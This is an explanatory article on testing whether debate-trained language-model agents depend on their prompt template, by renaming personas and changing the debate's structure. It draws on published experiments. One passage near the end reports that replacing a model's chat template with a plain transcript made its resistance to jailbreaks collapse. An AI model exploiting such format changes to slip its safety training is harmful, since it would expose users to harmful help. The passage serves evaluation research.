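# Testing Whether a Language-Model Agent Depends on Its Prompt Template by Changing Persona Names and Debate Structure

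## What the test asks of a model

A language model receives each question inside a longer text called the prompt. A program builds the prompt by inserting the question into a prompt template, the wording and layout that stay the same from one question to the next. If developers train a model on one template and measure high accuracy on the same template, they cannot tell from the score whether the model learned the task or learned to respond to that template. One way to check is to change the template, keep the questions and measure accuracy again. When several copies of a model debate each question, the template also includes the debaters' names and the rules of the debate, and a tester can change those too.

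An invented example shows how such a test might be interpreted. A company tunes a model on debates among three agents, named Agent 1, Agent 2 and Agent 3 in the prompt. Each debate has two rounds. The agents first answer separately, then read each other's answers and answer again, and a majority vote on the second answers decides the result. The tuned model scores 80.0% on 500 questions (400 correct). The company then renames the agents Alice, Bob and Carol, adds a third round, and has the agents speak in turn after the first round, so that Bob sees Alice's newest answer before giving his own. The model now scores 78.0% on the same questions (390 correct), and the company concludes that it has learned more than a template.

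Perhaps it has. But "more than a template" can mean several things, and the two scores support some of them much better than others.

### Agents, names and descriptions

A language-model agent is a language model that a program calls repeatedly, each time with a prompt that states the agent's task and the results so far. In most debate research, the agents are copies of a single model, so they differ only in their prompts and in the randomness in how the model picks words.

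*DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical debate template for mathematics questions. The first line identifies the model by number as an agent in a multi-agent debate. The template then has slots for the problem, the agent's own previous answer, the other agents' solutions and the round number. The rest is fixed text that instructs the agent to look for errors in every solution, including its own, and specifies a format for the final answer.

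The agent number in that template is a persona name, which is only a label. A persona description specifies the character, expertise or goal the agent should adopt. One prompt in *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) has both the label "Careful_Reader" and, below it, a description instructing the model to watch for qualifiers such as "always" and "never" and to prefer simple textbook truths. A tester can replace the label with "Agent 3" without changing these instructions. Replacing the description would change them, which may affect accuracy for reasons unrelated to training.

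The effect can be large enough to matter. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), Yilun Du and colleagues normally gave all agents the same prompt. When they gave the agents different opening prompts instead, accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, rose from 71.1 to 74.2 without any training, a bigger change than the two points in the invented example. A tester who changes descriptions along with names therefore cannot attribute the result to the names. This mistake is easy to make because names and descriptions often share a sentence. For example, a template in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) has a slot for the debater's name in the same line that describes the debater as an expert.

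### How a debate runs

Most later work follows the procedure of Du and colleagues. Each agent first receives the question alone and writes an answer with its reasoning. The program then copies the answers, whole or in summary, into new prompts, so that every agent can read what the others wrote. Each agent writes a revised answer, and the exchange can repeat for further rounds. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) expresses the revision step as a formula:

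$$g_i^t \sim l_i\big(P_{\text{debate}}(q,\; o_i^t,\; g_i^{t-1})\big)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $o_i^t$ is the other agents' responses from the previous round, $g_i^{t-1}$ is agent $i$'s own previous response, and $l_i$ is the model that produces the new one. The template $P_{\text{debate}}$ combines $q$, $o_i^t$ and $g_i^{t-1}$ into a single text. Renaming the agents changes $P_{\text{debate}}$ but not $q$. Changing the debate structure usually changes $o_i^t$ as well, because the number of agents and the speaking order determine which responses each agent sees. That gives the model different information and can change accuracy even in a model that never trained on debates.

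Debates also differ in how they end. In *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025), the final answer is the majority vote of the last round. Srivastava and colleagues stop the debate once all agents agree, and otherwise take a vote after at most five rounds. In other debates, a judge reads the competing arguments and picks a winner. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) call these judged debates adversarial and the others deliberative in *MADA-RL*. The company's debates are deliberative because its agents are solving a shared problem and have nobody to persuade.

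### Training on debates

Developers tune models on debates in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning they supply prompts together with finished responses, and training raises the probability of each successive word of the response, given the prompt. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, a scoring rule rewards them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more probable. A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of responses to one question and gives each an advantage of

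$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$ and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Preference training is a close relative, which uses examples of better and worse responses. All of these methods adjust how a model responds to a question in a particular wrapping, so any of them could in principle tie the skill to the wrapping.

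*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) shows how uniform the prompt format of debate training data can be. It collected debate transcripts by humans and GPT-4 and reformatted all of them to match its own prompt templates. It also mixed in one ordinary instruction-following example for every two debate samples so that the model would keep its ability to follow instructions.

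Since 2025, several groups have trained models on debates and reported that the gains carry over to new material, so whether a model depends on its prompt template now matters in practice. The groups' methods differ a good deal in what the model sees during training.

Srivastava and colleagues use GRPO to train a single model on the results of debates so that it can answer alone. From each debate they keep only the question, the consensus answer and a condensed line of reasoning. The model receives two points of reward for matching the consensus and half a point for any response with the prescribed tags around its reasoning and answer, so the training does reward one feature of format. After training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, six models gained between 1.0 and 9.2 points on GSM-Plus, a harder extension of the same set. On CommonsenseQA, which contains no mathematics, the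 results ranged from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 3.5 across the two training sets they tried. Srivastava and colleagues infer that the models learned general reasoning heuristics rather than memorising patterns in one dataset. These transfer tests change the questions, but they do not show how the tuned model would perform in a debate of an unfamiliar form.

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) describes Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment, or MACA. Its set-up is close to the invented one, with three copies of a model, two rounds and 500 test questions for each main benchmark. MACA sorts the final responses into those that agree with the majority and those that dissent, then trains the model to favour the majority's, keeping the other agents' replies in the prompt. Preference training raised an 8-billion-parameter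 Llama model's score in debates on MATH, a set of high-school problems, from 32.8% to 59.7%. Supervised fine-tuning on the majority's responses reached only 34.1%.

The MACA paper compares training the Llama model with and without the other agents' replies in the prompt. Training with the replies gave a lower average accuracy in the first round, 46.4% against 49.9%, but a higher one in the final round, 57.8% against 51.5%. So part of the model's gain appears only when the prompt includes other agents' answers. That part could come from skill in weighing another agent's reasoning, or from a habit that depends on the layout in which the replies always arrived. An experiment with only one layout cannot distinguish between these explanations.

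Samanta and colleagues also test transfer to new benchmarks. A small Qwen model went from 0.5% to 16.8% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Because 0.5% is far worse than guessing, some of that gain probably comes from learning to finish with a readable answer inside the 256-token limit, although the team attributes most of its gains overall to better problem-solving.

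*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes nearest to testing unfamiliar debate formats. Its method, self-debate reinforcement learning (SDRL), samples several solutions from a model and picks two. It presents them as a conversation in which the model gave one solution and another agent replied with the other. The model then writes a final answer and earns a reward if that answer is correct. The test prompt is worded and laid out differently, with all the agents' opinions in one message. The main tests use five agents. Further tests use three or seven agents, more rounds, prompts that assign roles, debates in which each agent sees only some of the others, and debates in which a central agent collects the responses.

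SDRL did well under these changes. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and five agents, its average accuracy after debate on four mathematics benchmarks was 61.6%, against 53.6% for a baseline that had reinforcement learning without the debate part. Some of what the model learned in the training layout clearly carried over to the test layout. But these results compare two models in the same test format. A template test would compare one model's score in its training format with its score in a changed one, and that comparison is missing here. There are also no persona names to change, because both SDRL templates refer only to "another agent" or "one of the agents".

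Two further projects show that what a test should look for depends on how the model was trained. Pulici and colleagues train separate critics and reward them for being right where the first-round agents were wrong. These critics are trained only on prompts that contain other agents' answers, so their skill may depend on their place in the debate. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) train one model on reasoning extracted from debate logs, and write that the method "abstracts away agent roles and interaction structures". This describes how they prepare the training material, and doesn't establish that the trained model works independently of any template. Their average gains were 4–6% on the kind of data used in training and 1–3% on other data.

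### What "more than a template" can mean

Template memorisation is good performance that depends on features of the training template that the task does not require. If the company's model answered well only when its debaters were called Agent 1, Agent 2 and Agent 3, that would be template memorisation, because no arithmetic problem depends on what a debater is called. A related term is prompt-specific overfitting. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) looks for something similar in single models by comparing how the same model responds to unseen paraphrases of the instruction before and after fine-tuning.

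Item memorisation means recalling the answer to a particular question seen in training, whatever the template. If some of the company's 500 questions were in the training data, the model might reproduce their answers whether the persona was named Alice or Agent 1. A steady score after the names change is therefore not evidence against item memorisation.

Abstraction is the use of a learned procedure that carries over to templates and settings absent from training. It is what people usually hope for when they say that a model has learned more than a template, but the phrase covers weaker claims too:

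- The model does not need the exact strings of the training template.
- The model reads altered instructions and obeys them.
- The model has a procedure that works in new settings.

The company's model still answered 390 questions correctly after the names and layout changed, which is decent evidence that it does not depend on the exact strings.

Consistent performance across reworded prompts is poor evidence that a model reads the instructions, because a model that ignores them can also perform consistently. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) describes this in models tuned on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed prompt appeared to teach the models to map the current state of the puzzle to a solution and ignore the instructions, which never changed. Training on varied prompts markedly improved performance on unseen versions of the instructions.

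If the company's model also uses only the question and ignores the text around it, its scores with Agent 1 and with Alice would be about equal. The new prompt might also tell Bob to check Alice's arithmetic without giving an answer of his own. If Bob answers the problem anyway, the vote counts his answer and the score stays at 78.0%. Someone would have to read Bob's response to find out whether he followed the instruction.

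The gap is even wider for abstraction. Debate training should teach a model to compare rival solutions, find the flaw in one of them, and keep or change its answer accordingly. A model can reach respectable final accuracy without doing any of this, because agents often have the right answer before they read anyone else's. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter baseline model averaged 52.8% when the agents voted on their first answers and 52.9% after a round of debate, which helped on some benchmarks and hurt on others.

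If the company's model resembles that baseline, it could get most of its 390 correct answers by solving each question alone, and the renamed, longer, reordered debate would have contributed very little. Evidence for abstraction would have to come from debates in which the agents need the procedure to reach the right answer, and the two overall scores of 80.0% and 78.0% do not isolate those debates. The company could, for instance, put the model among five agents on a subject absent from training, choose questions that most of the agents initially get wrong, and count how often the group recovers before and after tuning.

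## Changing the persona names

The company in the invented example renamed its agents and rearranged their debate at the same time, so nobody can tell which change caused the two-point drop. Names are easier to change alone. A debate among Alice, Bob and Carol can have the same rounds, speaking order and voting rule as a debate among Agents 1, 2 and 3, and the correct answers to the questions stay the same.

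### Replacing a name everywhere

A debate program usually holds each name in several places. A tester should look for it in:

- the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions and often its own name
- headings and cross-references in the transcript, such as "Agent 1's solution"
- worked examples, if the prompt has any
- the prompt for a judge or summariser, if the debate uses one
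- the stop strings, which are pieces of text that make the program cut off a response (often the next speaker's name, so that one agent doesn't write another's lines)
- the answer parser, which is the code that finds the final answer in a response and may search for a phrase like "Agent 2's final answer"

If the tester misses one place where an old name appears, the prompt might introduce Bob and then ask for Agent 2's opinion. A fall in accuracy could then come from the inconsistent names. An old name left in the parser can lower the score even when every response is right.

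Names also appear in what the agents write. The tester can rerun the whole debate under the new names, which shows how the complete system behaves, but the first-round answers will then differ from the old ones partly by chance. The tester can instead keep the saved first-round answers, swap the names in them and rerun only the later rounds. This isolates the effect of the names better, because the agents read the same arguments in both versions.

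*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) shows how to choose replacement names. It replaced every character's name in 341 grade-school mathematics problems with a randomly drawn alternative, then discarded any pair of original and renamed problems in which the change created ambiguity. Debates need the same check, because if a problem is about Alice's apples and one of the debaters is also named Alice, "Alice's total is wrong" could refer to either of them. The experiment also ran each model at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable next word, so that random word choice would not add to the differences between versions.

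One set of new names is not enough. Alice, Bob and Carol, for example, appear together in that order in many textbook puzzles, so they may be unusually easy for a model. The company could draw ten sets of three names and shuffle which agent gets which name, so that no name always belongs to the first speaker. If nine sets score about 80% and the tenth scores 70%, a test with only one set could have produced either score, and the tenth set needs a closer look.

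### How different the new name should be

The prompts below run roughly from the weakest change to the strongest. Each gives the same job to one of three agents.

| Label | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Original | You are Agent 2. Agent 1 answered 42 and Agent 3 answered 45. Look for errors in both answers. |
| Another common name | You are Bob. Alice answered 42 and Carol answered 45. Look for errors in both answers. |
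| Rare name | You are Caspian. Isolde answered 42 and Thaddeus answered 45. Look for errors in both answers. |
| Neutral code | You are KX. RV answered 42 and TQ answered 45. Look for errors in both answers. |
| No name | One answer is 42 and another is 45. Look for errors in both answers. |
| Role word, usual meaning | Skeptics look for errors and supporters look for strengths. You are a skeptic. The other answers are 42 and 45. |
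| Role word, meaning reversed | Supporters look for errors and skeptics look for strengths. You are a supporter. The other answers are 42 and 45. |

A model that fails when "Agent 2" is renamed "Bob" depends on the exact strings of its training template. Few models are likely to be that brittle, since both labels are common in ordinary text. Passing this test therefore rules out only the crudest template memorisation. Rare names and codes are a harder test, because the model has to keep track of speakers by labels it has seldom or never seen in that position.

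Removing the names altogether may leave an agent in a longer debate unable to tell which answers came from the same speaker. Accuracy could fall for that reason, so a fall would not show that the model had memorised anything.

Role words carry associations. The last two prompts should be compared with each other, because only they contain a definition. An agent that follows the definition does the same work in both, while one that relies on its prior idea of a skeptic will look for errors in the first and may be lenient about them in the second.

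### Knights, knaves and a memorisation score

Xie, Huang and colleagues tried several of these changes on logic puzzles in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024). The puzzles take place on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one, Oliver claims that he is a knight and that Jacob is a knave. Jacob claims that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight. The only consistent solution is that Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave.

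The team fine-tuned two models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, on puzzles with two to eight people. There was a separate training run for each group size, with 1,000 puzzles in most of them. They then altered the puzzles in six ways. Two of the alterations change the logic, and with it the solution:

- replace one person's whole statement
- change one element of a statement, for example from "Jacob is a knave" to "Jacob is a knight"

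The other four change the wording and keep the underlying logic:

- give the characters rare names, such as Zephyr or Elowen
- replace knight and knave with another pair, such as saint and sinner or sage and fool
- present the statements in a different order
- swap the roles, so that knaves tell the truth and knights lie

To summarise the results, the team defined a memorisation score for a model $f$ on a set of puzzles $D$:

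$$\text{LiMem}(f; D) = \text{Acc}(f; D) \times \big(1 - \text{CR}(f; D)\big)$$

$\text{Acc}$ is the model's accuracy on the original puzzles. $\text{CR}$, the consistency ratio, is the share of those solved puzzles that the model still solves after the alteration. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles, and 54 of those 90 after the names change. The consistency ratio is 54/90, or 0.6, and the score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, meaning the model solved 36 of the 100 puzzles only in their original form.

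A low score can be a sign of either reasoning or low accuracy. A model that solves 10 puzzles and keeps 5 of them scores only 0.05 because it can hardly solve any. Xie and colleagues therefore count a low score as a sign of reasoning only when accuracy is high.

The company could compute the same score for its debates to measure what share of questions go from right to wrong, which can't be worked out from the two accuracies. If 380 of the 400 questions it first got right stay right after the change and 10 others become right, the total is 390 and the score is 20/500, or 0.04. If only 330 stay right and 60 others become right, the total is still 390, but the score is 0.14. Some answers would change even with the same template, because the company's agents pick their words partly at random, which the puzzle experiments avoided by using temperature zero. The company would first have to compare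 two runs of its original template to find out how high the score is without any change.

"Memorisation score" is also a rather strong name for a measure of inconsistency. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) treats memorisation similarly, but mentions an alternative definition, under which a model has memorised an answer if removing a similar example from the training data changes that answer. That definition ties the failure directly to the training data. Testing with an altered puzzle can't establish this link, because an awkward name might also cause a model that never saw the original to fail.

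On training puzzles with eight people, the fine-tuned models scored around 0.5. Scores were generally higher when the logic changed than when only the wording did. So the models often solved a familiar puzzle with new names but failed on a new puzzle that closely resembled it.

#### Reversed roles

Swapping the roles had a far larger effect than the other wording changes. Accuracy dropped to nearly zero, and Llama's memorisation score was about 0.8. Xie and colleagues suggest the models associate knights with honesty and ignore the new definition. The researchers call the swap "somewhat adversarial" and base their main conclusions on the milder changes.

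Memorising the puzzles could produce the same result. A model that repeats the answer it learned for the original puzzle will get every person's role wrong, because each truth-teller is now a knave. It would score zero, whereas random guessing would solve one in eight of the three-person puzzles. A tester could separate the two explanations by reversing the roles in puzzles that were not in the training data. A model with a fixed idea of knights should still struggle with these, even though it would have no stored answer to repeat.

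Models can also make this kind of mistake without a tester's fine-tuning. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) altered well-known riddles and logic puzzles, often until the solution was trivial, and gave them to eleven models. The best models were nearly perfect on the familiar versions but did much worse on the altered ones, where models usually repeated the reasoning that solved the original. Prompts that encouraged structured thinking helped, but accuracy on the altered puzzles remained lower. If the company's model fails with reversed role words, the debate training may not be the cause, so the company should try the same prompts on the base model.

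#### Memorising and reasoning together

The puzzle experiments also show that a model can have a high memorisation score and still be learning to reason. As training went on, Llama's score rose, even though the share of its solved puzzles that it failed after an alteration fell. This can happen because the score also depends on accuracy. For example, a model might at first solve 20 of 100 puzzles and fail 16 of those once they are altered, for a score of 0.16. Later it might solve 90 and fail 45 of those once they are altered, for a score of 0.45. It would then solve 45 puzzles in both forms, up from 4.

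Results on unseen puzzles support this reading, because memorising individual puzzles cannot explain better accuracy on new ones. Training on puzzles of one size generally improved accuracy on other sizes. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no reasoning steps, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Llama improved even when every training answer contained at least one error, but GPT-4o mini did not. The company should likewise not treat evidence of memorisation as proof that its model learned nothing else.

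Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, used the same memorisation score to compare reinforcement learning with fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight people from 19% to 89%, with little or no increase in the memorisation score. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct responses raised the score quickly but improved test accuracy only slightly. The team concludes that fine-tuning leads the model to memorise, while reinforcement learning leads it to generalise.

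That conclusion goes too far for a test of prompt templates. The *Logic-RL* comparison used only two alterations, changing a statement and reordering the statements, and did not rename anyone. The training also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer inside prescribed tags, and neither alteration changed the instructions about those tags. The model could therefore be good at new puzzles and still depend on the prompt around them.

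### Names inside the question

Renaming the debater Agent 1 changes the template but leaves the question intact, unlike renaming a character in a puzzle. If a model has memorised a question about Sophie's toys, for example, changing Sophie's name to Maria may disrupt its recall.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on names in questions. The researchers turned 100 GSM8K questions into patterns with slots for names and numbers, then filled the slots to make 50 versions of the set. They tested 25 models with eight worked examples in each prompt. When only the names changed, accuracy varied noticeably but stayed fairly close to accuracy on the original questions. It fell more when the numbers changed, and most when both did.

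When both names and numbers changed, one model's accuracy differed by more than 12 points between its best and worst versions, and another's by about 15. Each version has only 100 questions, so chance could explain much of that spread. But chance does not explain why accuracy on the original questions was on the high side for 21 of the 25 models. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original questions were in the training data. If so, the new versions revealed item memorisation, which changing persona names would not have detected.

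These were models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones can be much steadier. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned in ordinary language through 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems and their originals. Its accuracy was 1.3 points lower on the modified problems, and 1.8% of problems "broke", meaning that the model solved the original but not the modified version. If both figures are shares of the full 1,000, about 18 problems broke and about 5 were solved only in the modified version. The company's two-point fall is similar, though it came from changing the template, not the questions.

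### Why names are not always inert

Some names are associated with famous problems. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which a model failed after "Linda" was changed to "Bob", though the logic of the task was the same. Linda is from a classic psychology question about probability, so the model may have relied on her name to recall the standard solution.

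In a debate, labels also tell an agent whose answer it is reading. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, measured how much this matters. Their ordinary prompt introduces one answer as the agent's own most recent opinion and the next as another agent's. They looked at cases in which an agent and its peer disagreed in the previous round, and defined two quantities:

$$\text{Conformity} = P(n = b \mid a \neq b)$$

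$$\text{Obstinacy} = P(n = a \mid a \neq b)$$

Here $a$ is the agent's own previous answer, $b$ is its peer's previous answer and $n$ is the agent's new answer. Conformity is how often the agent switches to its peer's answer after a disagreement, and obstinacy is how often it keeps its own. The two need not add up to one, because the agent can also choose a third answer.

Choi and colleagues then gave the agents an anonymised prompt, which presents both answers as opinions from agents, so an agent can't tell which answer is its own. They tested Qwen-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on the professional medicine questions in MMLU. With the ordinary prompt, its conformity was 0.800 and its obstinacy 0.192, a gap of 0.608. With the anonymised prompt, the figures were 0.512 and 0.488, a gap of 0.024, so the agents chose between the two answers about equally often.

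The team explains the gap with a model of how an agent updates its beliefs:

$$\text{Conformity} - \text{Obstinacy} = \frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer}} - \alpha_{\text{own}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{own}})}{\lVert \alpha \rVert_1}$$

$\alpha_{\text{peer}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{own}}$ measure how strongly the agent already believed each answer. $w_{\text{peer}}$ and $w_{\text{own}}$ are the extra weights the agent gives an answer because of its source, and the denominator is the total weight on all possible answers. Without the labels, the agent has no basis for weighting the sources differently, so the second bracket should be zero. The first should average to zero when all the agents are copies of one model.

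Most of the results fit this account, though some fit it loosely. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the labels pushed agents towards their peers' answers. But Llama-8B's gap on the medical questions went from 0.151 to −0.157, so its agents favoured their own answers without the labels. The anonymised prompt also shuffles the two answers, whereas the ordinary one always puts the agent's own answer first, so some of the effect could come from the order.

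The anonymised prompt still numbers the answers as "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2", so despite its title it is not quite the "no name" prompt in the table above. It removes the distinction between the agent's own answer and its peer's. If the company replaces Agent 2 with Bob but still tells Bob which answer is his, it has no reason to expect a change like Qwen-32B's. It might see one if its new template happens to drop the words "your previous answer".

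#### What happened to accuracy

Accuracy stayed largely unchanged for all three models the team tested, across four benchmarks, even though the agents treated each other's answers very differently.

For example, suppose Alice has the right answer and Bob has a wrong one. Whether they swap answers or both keep their own, one of them is still right. Choi and colleagues prove a more general version for agents that are copies of one language model. In their model of belief updating, the expected probability of each answer stays the same from one round to the next, with or without labels, because removing a label gives the agents no new evidence about the question.

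Real agents do read the arguments, and anonymity seems to have helped them a little. With anonymity, Qwen-32B agents answering the medical questions gave up a right answer for a peer's wrong one 64.3% less often, but a wrong answer for a peer's right one only 14.9% less often. Both kinds of switch require one agent to be right and the other wrong, which limits their effect on the overall score.

Accuracy alone is therefore a poor way for the company to measure whether the names matter. It should also record how often agents switch after a disagreement, and in which direction. It should do this before changing the number of rounds, because the bias in Choi and colleagues' experiments grew from the first round of debate to the second. The company added a third round along with the new names, and the extra round alone could have made any effect of the labels larger or smaller.

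### When a description changes what agents do

The line between a role word and a persona description is not sharp, and the effect of a description is harder to predict. Choi and colleagues also ran debates on the medical questions in which one agent's prompt described it as a doctor and another's as a highly capable AI assistant. Agents that disagreed with the doctor switched to its answer 52% of the time, compared with 64% for the assistant. The doctor's description gave it no special authority, perhaps because both agents got about 80% of the questions right when working alone.

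Describing the audience had a clearer effect in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. The researchers first established which side each of four models took on 145 subjective questions, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military may misuse. They then asked the models which side they would defend before a judge. One version of the prompt described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's earlier position, and the other didn't describe the judge.

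All four models seldom changed sides without the description but did so far more often with it. A McNemar test, which compares paired yes-or-no outcomes, gave p < 0.0001 for both the debate and the one-sided consultation. The actual judge received no persona and had instructions to be objective, so the models were reacting only to words in their own prompts.

These questions have no correct answers, so the experiment does not measure accuracy. A change of side is also not evidence of template memorisation, because the prompt told the models to win the judge over, and a description of the judge is useful for that task. A debater's name should not be useful for it, and the template has a separate slot for the name, so a tester can change the name without changing the judge's description.

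## Changing the structure of the debate

Besides renaming its agents, the company in the invented example added a third round and had them speak in turn. These structural changes can affect accuracy even without debate training, so a lower score alone doesn't show that an agent depends on the template.

### Layout changes and working changes

A layout change alters the headings, the delimiters between answers, the markers that open each turn, or the order of the prompt's sections. A procedural change alters the number of agents or rounds, the speaking order, who sees which answers, or whether a vote or a judge decides the result. Only layout changes leave the agents with the same information and amount of computation, so only they are pure format perturbations.

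| Change to the company's template | Kind | What happens to the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tags replace quotation marks around each answer | Layout | They read the same answers |
| The question moves from the top of the prompt to the bottom | Layout | They read the same text in another order |
| A summary replaces each full answer | Working | They lose some of the reasoning |
| Carol no longer sees Alice's answer | Working | Carol has less to compare |
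| The debate has a third round | Working | They read and write more |
| A judge replaces the majority vote | Working | They may need to persuade someone |

Small changes of wording can affect how a debate works. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* includes two versions of the instruction to revise. The agent is told either to answer "based off the opinion of other agents" or to use that opinion "as additional advice". Du and colleagues found that prompts like the second made agents more stubborn, which led to longer debates and better final answers. A tester who rewrites the instructions while tidying the layout could accidentally have the same effect.

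### Replacing a whole chat template

Chat models usually train on conversations in a fixed chat template, which marks where each turn begins and ends. Removing the template is about the largest layout change a tester can make. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) did this with their own models in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*.

Their main aim was to teach a model values early in training. They inserted short first-person comments, based on a written set of values, into about 10% of the documents in the first stage of training. A special marker preceded each comment and later opened each of the model's turns in training on 300,000 conversations. Other models went through the same later training without having seen the comments.

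For the template test, the team kept the models' weights fixed and replaced the chat template with a plain transcript whose lines began with "User:" or "Assistant:". The transcript started with five short factual exchanges, such as one about the capital of France, and ended with the test question. In the main text, the team describes a smaller change, from the special marker to the ordinary word "assistant", but the full transcript is in the appendix.

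The effect of changing the template depended on what the team measured. Average accuracy on general benchmarks changed by at most 3 points, and the models' answers to multiple-choice questions about values barely changed. But resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to extract harmful help, broke down in all the models. The models trained on the inserted comments lost the most resistance.

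This test changed the prompt's content as well as its layout, because it added five exchanges. In all five the assistant answers at once, which may encourage a model to go along with a harmful request. The effect on accuracy may also be larger than the 3-point figure, because the team normally runs three of its general benchmarks without a chat template. A cleaner test would first add the five exchanges inside the trained template and then remove the template, so that the second step changed only the layout.

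The company can test its debates more cleanly by reusing saved first-round answers, as in the test of names. It would paste them word for word into a plain transcript with no familiar headings and ask the agents for their second answers. Any consistent difference in accuracy would come from the layout.

### How much of the gain comes from voting

Changes that leave the debate working are harder to interpret, partly because the debate may contribute little to the score. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared five-agent debates with a majority vote on the agents' first answers. They used seven benchmarks and two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. The table shows average accuracy.

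| Method | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on five first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds, everyone sees everyone | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds, everyone sees everyone | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Two rounds, each agent sees only some others | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Two rounds, a central agent combines the answers | 65.5% | 60.9% |

The vote did better on average with both models, although debate did better on some benchmarks. The vote also required fewer responses. Choi and colleagues count rounds from the first revision, so a two-round debate among five agents takes 15 responses, while the vote takes five.

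Their explanation uses the belief-updating model from their work on identity labels, in which an agent's expected belief in each answer stays the same from round to round. To see why, suppose an agent spreads a total weight $A$ over the possible answers and gives a share $p$ of it to the right one. It then reads $n$ answers from agents with the same beliefs, and adds one unit of weight to an answer each time it appears. On average $np$ of the answers it reads are right, so its expected new share is

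$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{new}}] = \frac{pA + np}{A + n} = p$$

The experiments roughly matched this prediction: the average accuracy of the five agents, measured before any vote, stayed nearly flat from round to round.

The group's score can fall even if the average agent's accuracy does not, because a vote works best when agents make different mistakes. If three agents are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, a majority of them will be right 78.4% of the time. If they debate until they all agree, and each is still right 70% of the time, the vote is right only 70% of the time. An extra round of debate could therefore lower the group's accuracy even if the model has not memorised the template.

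Other experiments have found that debate can improve accuracy much more. Du and colleagues had three ChatGPT agents debate arithmetic problems for two rounds. The agents scored 81.8%, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote and 67.0% for a single agent. Choi and colleagues found the reverse with Qwen, which scored 99% on arithmetic with a majority vote and 76% after two rounds of debate. The belief-updating model uses only the number of agents giving each answer, not their reasons, so it leaves out the case in which one agent spots another's error and explains it convincingly.

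Debate may outperform voting more often when agents differ. Choi and colleagues gave Qwen agents different personas, such as doctor and psychologist, on a set of medical questions. Debate then scored up to 84.2%, slightly above voting's 82.4%. But on grade-school mathematics, with personas such as economist and lawyer, voting still scored much higher.

### More agents and more rounds

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, changed features of a debate one at a time. Their agents solved knights-and-knaves puzzles like those described earlier, with added spies, who may lie or tell the truth. In the default version, three different models each proposed a full solution, then discussed the puzzle's characters one by one, revising their answers as they went. The researchers added a fourth agent, doubled the number of passes through the characters, showed agents each other's confidence,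 or let them choose which character to discuss first. They ran 100 puzzles in each version.

The team solved 17.3% of the four-character puzzles before the debate and 69.3% after it. Exchanging arguments may not account for all of the gain, because the debate also gave the agents much more room to work through the puzzle, and an outside model settled any ties.

A regression estimated how much each feature contributed to the share of characters that the team identified correctly. An additional agent was associated with a statistically significant gain of 6.6 points. The estimates for an additional pass (1.9 points), visible confidence (2.3 points) and keeping the same order of discussion (3.5 points) were not significant.

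Wu and colleagues conclude that structural features matter little compared with the ability of the models. That is reasonable for someone designing a debate, but it doesn't help the company much. The standard error on the additional pass is 1.5 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 5, and the company is trying to explain a change of only 2. The estimate for an additional agent has a different problem. The fourth agent was the strongest available, so some of the 6.6 points probably came from its ability and would not appear if the company added another copy of its own model.

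*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) varied the numbers of agents and rounds over a wider range, using copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on StrategyQA, a set of questions that take several steps of reasoning. Accuracy tended to rise slightly as the number of agents went from one to ten, with rounds fixed at three. With three agents, it tended to fall slightly as the number of rounds before the vote went from one to ten, apart from a sudden jump at the tenth. Du and colleagues (2023) had reported gains from both more agents and more rounds. The evidence therefore supports adding agents but is mixed on adding rounds.

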